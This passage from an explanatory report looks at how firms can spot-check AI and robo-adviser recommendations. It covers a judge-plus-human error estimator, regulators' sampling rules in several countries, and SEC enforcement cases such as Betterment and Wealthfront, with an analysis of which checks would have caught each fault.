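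(1/*N*) Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The first sum covers all *N* recommendations and the second covers the *n* in the random sample. Suppose the judge flags 5.85% of the month's output. In a sample of 300 recommendations, the judge flags 18 and people find three faulty. The correction is (3 − 18)/300, or −5%, so the estimated error rate is 0.85%.

With this judge, the method makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is 1.27 percentage points, compared with 0.57 if the firm uses only the human marks. The judge misjudges 5% of the recommendations when only 1% are faulty, so correcting its mistakes adds more uncertainty than its verdicts remove. If its false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 5%, the standard error would fall to 0.26 points.

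Choi and colleagues describe later versions that give the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less useful. In the example, the best weight counts each flag as about 0.15 of a fault, which reduces the standard error from 0.57 to 0.54 points. About 45 extra reviews a month would give the same reduction, which is far smaller than the gain from sampling the flagged and unflagged groups separately. Choi and colleagues also cite a version that combines the correction with stratified sampling. Other studies they cite show that estimating the weight from few human marks can add substantial uncertainty. A month's sample contains only about three faulty recommendations, so the firm should set the weight from earlier months' reviews.

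## What regulators require, and what cases of faulty automated advice show

Several regulators expect people to check automated advice, but their rules and guidance do not say how many items a firm should read. The published enforcement cases involve older systems with fixed rules. For more than three years, some of those systems fell short of what clients had been promised.

### Rules that ask for a sample

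ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016) gives the most detailed guidance on spot-checks. The Australian regulator expects a firm to have a suitably qualified person review a sample of its automated advice for compliance with the law. Reviewers should use their judgement, seek more information when needed, and avoid treating the review as a "tick-a-box" exercise. ASIC expects frequent reviews when a service starts and "periodic and random" ones as it continues. It also suggests running test scenarios after any change to the algorithm.

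ASIC uses "must" for legal duties and "expect" for what firms should normally do to meet them. It expects sampling, so a firm may try to comply another way, but is then more likely to face questions. ASIC may also ask licence applicants how much human review they plan.

ASIC's guide is ten years old, and parts of it are hard to apply to language models. ASIC expects firms to document an algorithm's decision rules where relevant and to keep records of changes for seven years. A firm that rents a language model from a supplier cannot write down the model's decision rules, and may not know when the supplier has changed the model.

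The guidance on stopping is even harder to apply. If a firm finds an error in an algorithm that is likely to cause client losses or a breach of the law, ASIC expects it to stop giving advice until it fixes the error. This works well for a formula with the wrong tax rate, but a language model that misreads one filing in a hundred will probably still misread some after any repair. If every misreading counted as an error in the algorithm, the firm would be running a zero-tolerance acceptance plan and could have to suspend its service in most months. It would be more workable to stop for faults with a traceable cause, or when the error rate exceeds a preset limit, but the guide doesn't discuss this.

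A reviewer's finding can also trigger a legal deadline for reporting. Australian firms must notify ASIC within 30 days of first knowing of reasonable grounds to believe a reportable situation has arisen. ASIC also expects them to contact other clients who received inappropriate advice and compensate those who lost money.

A binding rule from the Central Bank of Bahrain (2019) uses almost the same words as ASIC's guide in places. Firms must check the quality of advice from their automated tools, and the checks "must include post-transaction sample testing". The rule doesn't require the sample to be random or specify who must read it, so a firm could apparently comply by testing a few convenient files. The rule also requires controls to suspend advice when a client gives conflicting answers to the risk questions, which software can check for every client.

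### A percentage that Singapore dropped

Singapore came closest to specifying how many recommendations firms must check, though only for human advisers. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS responds to feedback from consultation on enhancing pre- and post-transaction safeguards* (2023), the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) decided that a firm's independent sales audit unit must review product recommendations to "selected clients" after the transaction. Selected clients meet at least two of three criteria: being 62 or older, not being proficient in English, and having few school qualifications. MAS left the sampling requirements to a later consultation.

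MAS also proposed having the audit unit review 10% of transactions with clients who meet at least one of the criteria. It dropped the proposal after industry feedback, but said it would keep considering whether the requirement was needed. Small firms would have learned little from a 10% sample, as with any fixed percentage, because a firm with 200 such transactions would have reviewed only 20.

MAS exempted digital advisers, for the time being, from identifying selected clients and from checking the advice given to them before the transaction. A digital adviser that doesn't identify these clients has no list of them to sample from. Advice to a 70-year-old woman who speaks little English may therefore get fewer checks when it comes from software than when it comes from a person, even though the software cannot detect that she looks confused.

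For the Singapore review, MAS also sent mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, to test how advisers sell. The shoppers found weaknesses in the safeguards for vulnerable clients. This method suits AI systems well, since reviewers can test them in much the same way with invented clients.

### Guidance written for language models

In a 2024 circular on language models, Hong Kong's securities regulator says it expects a person to review the output before it reaches the user, with some flexibility. Taken literally, this would rule out relying on samples drawn after release. Whether a firm with thousands of recommendations a month can rely on such samples therefore depends largely on how much flexibility the regulator allows.

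US brokers have a more general duty under FINRA Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. The rule allows a risk-based approach to reviewing transactions and messages, so firms can target the business they consider riskiest.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, has a separate section on generative AI. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the section as a substantial expansion of the previous year's treatment. The report says firms may want to consider monitoring, which may include human review of model outputs and "regular checks for errors or bias". It does not define "regular" or specify how many outputs to check. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference in October 2026 that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI",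 according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He added that FINRA wants to see accountable people looking at the results.

FINRA has also warned about AI agents that act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's many steps can be hard to reconstruct, which makes it harder to test the agent and investigate incidents. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may not be able to tell which search or calculation went wrong.

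| Place | Date | Main check on advice | Sample size | Written for generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2016 | A qualified person reviews a sample | None | No |
| Bahrain | 2019 | The firm tests a sample after transactions | None | No |
| Singapore | 2023 | An audit unit reviews advice to selected clients after the transaction | Left to a later consultation | No, mainly for human advisers |
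| Hong Kong | 2024 | A person reviews output before the user gets it | None | Yes |
| United States (FINRA) | 2025 | Firms may include regular human checks | None | Yes, but under an older general rule |

Regulators have a good reason not to set a single sample size, since a firm that makes 200 simple recommendations a month faces very different risks from one that makes 200,000 on options. But without any numerical standard, a firm that reads a dozen recommendations a year can claim to be sampling. A regulator could instead set the highest error rate it will tolerate and the confidence level it requires, as auditors do, and let each firm calculate how many recommendations to read.

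### Five faults at two robo-advisers

The best-documented cases concern tax-loss harvesting. If a client's fund has fallen from $10,000 to $9,000, the software sells it and buys a similar one. The client stays invested and can use the $1,000 loss to reduce tax. The software follows fixed rules, so these cases are not evidence of how often a language model misreads a filing, but they show how long a fault in automated advice can go unnoticed.

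The details come from two settled SEC orders, *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) and *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023). Neither order describes a random review of client accounts, so the last column of the table is inference.

| Fault | Duration | Affected | How it came to light | What would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betterment scanned accounts every other day but advertised daily scans | Over 3 years | About 25,000 clients | Order does not say | Comparing scan logs with the advertising |
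| Betterment did not disclose limits on harvesting for clients with two kinds of portfolio | 16 months | At least 3,200 accounts | Order does not say | Comparing groups of accounts |
| Two Betterment databases did not connect properly, which switched harvesting off | Nearly 3 years | At least 150 accounts | An outside adviser's inquiry | A rule check |
| A Betterment coding error switched harvesting off for joint trust accounts | Over 2½ years | Over 600 accounts | A client's inquiry | A rule check, or a random sample of accounts |
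| Wealthfront did not monitor accounts for wash sales as it had promised | Over 3½ years | At least 31% of enrolled accounts | Order does not say | A rule check, or a random sample of whole accounts |

### When the system does nothing

Betterment's two coding errors switched off tax-loss harvesting for clients who had asked for it. The affected accounts produced no harvesting trades, so reviewers could not have found either error by randomly sampling the log of those trades. They would have had to sample from the list of clients.

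A sample of clients might have caught the errors. More than 275,000 accounts had enabled the service by January 2023. Even with that many accounts when the errors occurred, a random monthly sample of 300 would have had about a 48% chance of including at least one of the 600 joint trust accounts, and about a 15% chance of including one of the 150 accounts with the other error. The service probably had fewer accounts in those years, so the real chances would have been higher. Over more than 30 months, the samples would almost certainly have included accounts with each error.

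Recognising the fault would have been harder. An account can go months without a tax-loss harvest because nothing in it has lost value, so the reviewer would have had to compare the client's choice with the system's setting. From March 2016 to October 2017, Betterment did not keep accurate records of which clients had enabled the service, so a reviewer could have opened an affected account and found no sign of the fault.

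With good records, software could have found the missing accounts overnight by comparing the list of scanned accounts with an independent record of every client's choice. A check that relied on the faulty link between the databases might have repeated the error.

Trading recommendations can fail in the same way. Suppose a client's holding in one share rises above her firm's 10% limit and the AI system never recommends a sale. The omission leaves no entry in the log of 20,000 recommendations, so sampling the log can't reveal it. The firm has to sample clients as well, or check every account against the 10% limit whether or not the system has issued advice.

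### When every trade is correct

The change in scanning frequency affected far more clients, but a reviewer who checked individual trades would have found nothing wrong. Betterment began scanning on alternate days in January 2016 because of trading volume constraints. Each harvest could still be correct, but clients missed some opportunities on the days when the software did not scan. Betterment continued to promise daily scans in some marketing material until 2019.

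Even a small sample would have been enough, because a reviewer could have found the gap by comparing almost any account's scan log with the advertising. The number of accounts scanned each day must also have fallen by about half, which a statistical alarm would easily detect. But the engineers had made the change on purpose, so an alarm would have helped only if it reached the people responsible for the advertising.

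In July 2017, Betterment adopted a policy that required its compliance chief to consider whether software changes called for new disclosures, but the wrong descriptions stayed up for almost two more years. Until April 2021, according to the SEC, Betterment lacked adequate procedures to make sure that its engineers and compliance staff talked to each other.

The limits on clients with two kinds of portfolio were also deliberate. Betterment's own portfolios and those of outside managers sometimes held the same funds, and selling a fund in one while buying it in the other could have cancelled the tax benefit, so the software skipped some harvests. A reviewer checking a single account might well have approved this as sensible. To see the cost to these clients, a reviewer would have had to compare their harvested losses with those of clients who had one kind of portfolio.

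Betterment discovered two faults through outside inquiries, and both were expensive for the people affected. One cost at least 700 accounts about $1.1 million in potential tax benefits, or nearly $1,600 each on average. The other, which affected accounts with two kinds of portfolio, cost about $310 each on average. By contrast, clients affected by the change in scanning lost only $76 on average. Three averages are weak evidence, but clients probably rarely ask about small amounts, so a firm that waits for complaints may miss a fault that costs many people a little.

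### What happened after Betterment found the errors

Betterment fixed both coding errors soon after it learned of them, but did much less for the clients who had already lost money. It told clients affected by the database error that they may have missed opportunities in 2018, although it had determined that the error lasted nearly three years. It credited some of them a total of about $28,600 for that year. For the joint trust accounts, it wrongly concluded that no client had been harmed, and notified only the client who had asked.

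A spot-check can fail in the same way if reviewers correct only the recommendation they sampled. They need to find out what caused the error and when it began, and search for every other recommendation with the same cause. Firms need this search to identify the affected clients, whom ASIC expects them to contact and compensate.

Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, more than twice the roughly $4 million in tax benefits that clients lost. An SEC examination led to the investigation, according to the SEC's press release (2023). Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings, as is usual in settlements.

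### Wash sales at Wealthfront

A wash sale occurs when an investor sells a security at a loss and buys the same or a nearly identical one within 30 days. The investor then cannot use the loss to reduce that year's tax. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid transactions that might trigger wash sales, but its software was not programmed to do so. Wash sales could occur when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when clients directed a trade.

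In this case, the chance of finding the problem depended heavily on whether a spot-check covered whole accounts or single harvests. At least 31% of enrolled accounts had some wash sales between October 2012 and mid-May 2016, but wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the tax losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. By May 2016, a random sample of 15 accounts would have had a 99.6% chance of including at least one with a wash sale in its history. A reviewer who looked at single harvests would have found no wash sale in the great majority of them. A review on the day of the sale could also have missed wash sales caused by a purchase up to 30 days later.

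A rule check would have been better still. Software can look for purchases of the same security within 30 days of each sale at a loss, and could block such a trade by the rebalancing program or warn a client who is about to place one. "Substantially identical" securities are harder to define, but the firm could keep a list of funds that it treats as equivalent.

Wealthfront settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $250,000 penalty. The penalty also covered its payments to bloggers and undisclosed interests behind its advertising. The SEC announced the proceedings in December 2018 and described them as its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers.

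### What examiners found in 2021

SEC examiners later found weak checks at many other robo-advisers (*Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice*, 2021). Nearly all of the advisers examined received a deficiency letter, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021). Examiners also looked at matters such as marketing, data protection and registration, so a letter does not necessarily mean that an adviser gave faulty advice.

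The findings on testing are more relevant to spot-checks. *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*, a summary by the compliance vendor CSS, reports that many advisers lacked policies specific to automated advice, including policies for assessing whether their algorithms performed as intended.

The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2027, published in October 2026, include another look at whether algorithms lead to advice consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. Checking a sample of advice against client files gives a firm evidence on this point, which checking only the figures in its recommendations does not.

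### Conflicts that a file does not show

Two SEC cases from 2026 involve conflicts of interest around automated services. In the first, a robo-adviser kept 30% of certain accounts in cash. Mondaq's *SEC Charges Investment Adviser For Alleged Conflicts Disclosure Failures* explains that the firm's affiliates earned money from the cash, and that the firm chose the percentage partly to make up for charging no advisory fee. The firm did not disclose this and paid a $500,000 penalty.

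Every account in the programme had the 30% allocation, so a sample of any size would have included it. A reviewer might have asked why a client with decades to invest held so much cash, but would have needed to know what the affiliates earned to recognise the conflict. A rule check would have confirmed that each account held the intended 30%. Comparing the allocation with the investment method the firm described to clients would probably have been the best way to catch the problem, because the firm applied that method only to the other 70%.

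The second case shows that people can introduce a conflict of interest after software has made its recommendations. Zoe Financial used an algorithm to match people with investment advisers. Its salespeople then often suggested more advisers to those who had not booked a meeting, according to Newsfile's *SEC Charges Registered Investment Adviser Zoe Financial for Failure to Disclose Conflict* (2026). From January 2023, the company stood to gain financially if advisers in its network used its new support service. The algorithm did not factor in whether advisers used the service, but the salespeople's involvement created a conflict that the company did not adequately disclose until December 2024. The company paid $450,000.

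A random sample of the algorithm's matches would have missed this conflict. Zoe Financial could have looked for bias by comparing how often the algorithm and the salespeople suggested advisers who used the service. A trading firm whose brokers edit AI drafts needs to sample the version the client receives, and to keep the original draft so that reviewers can see what changed.

### No case yet on advice from a language model

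No SEC case published up to early November 2026 seems to concern clients who lost money because of faulty advice from a language model. This absence is weak evidence that the advice is sound, because enforcement is slow. The Wealthfront order came about two and a half years after the fault ended, and the Betterment order came four years after. With similar delays, an order about a fault that ends in late 2026 would appear in 2029 or 2030.

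The SEC's recent AI cases concern false claims about the technology. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes a case against Cryptoaiml, which allegedly advertised "AI-generated trading signals" with 98% accuracy. According to the SEC, it had no genuine trading platform and made no trades. Another company allegedly rented out AI trading bots that did not exist. Internal spot-checks of recommendations cannot expose such a scheme, because the people running it already know the claims are false.

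Even an honest firm can get into trouble over how it describes its checks. Suppose the hypothetical firm tells clients that experts review its AI's recommendations, when they read only 300 of them, or 1.5%. The statement is true of those 300, but a client could easily assume that it covers her own. It is ambiguous, unlike Wealthfront's plainly false claim to monitor all its accounts, but a regulator might still find it misleading. The firm can avoid the problem by telling clients that its experts review a random sample of recommendations after they go out.
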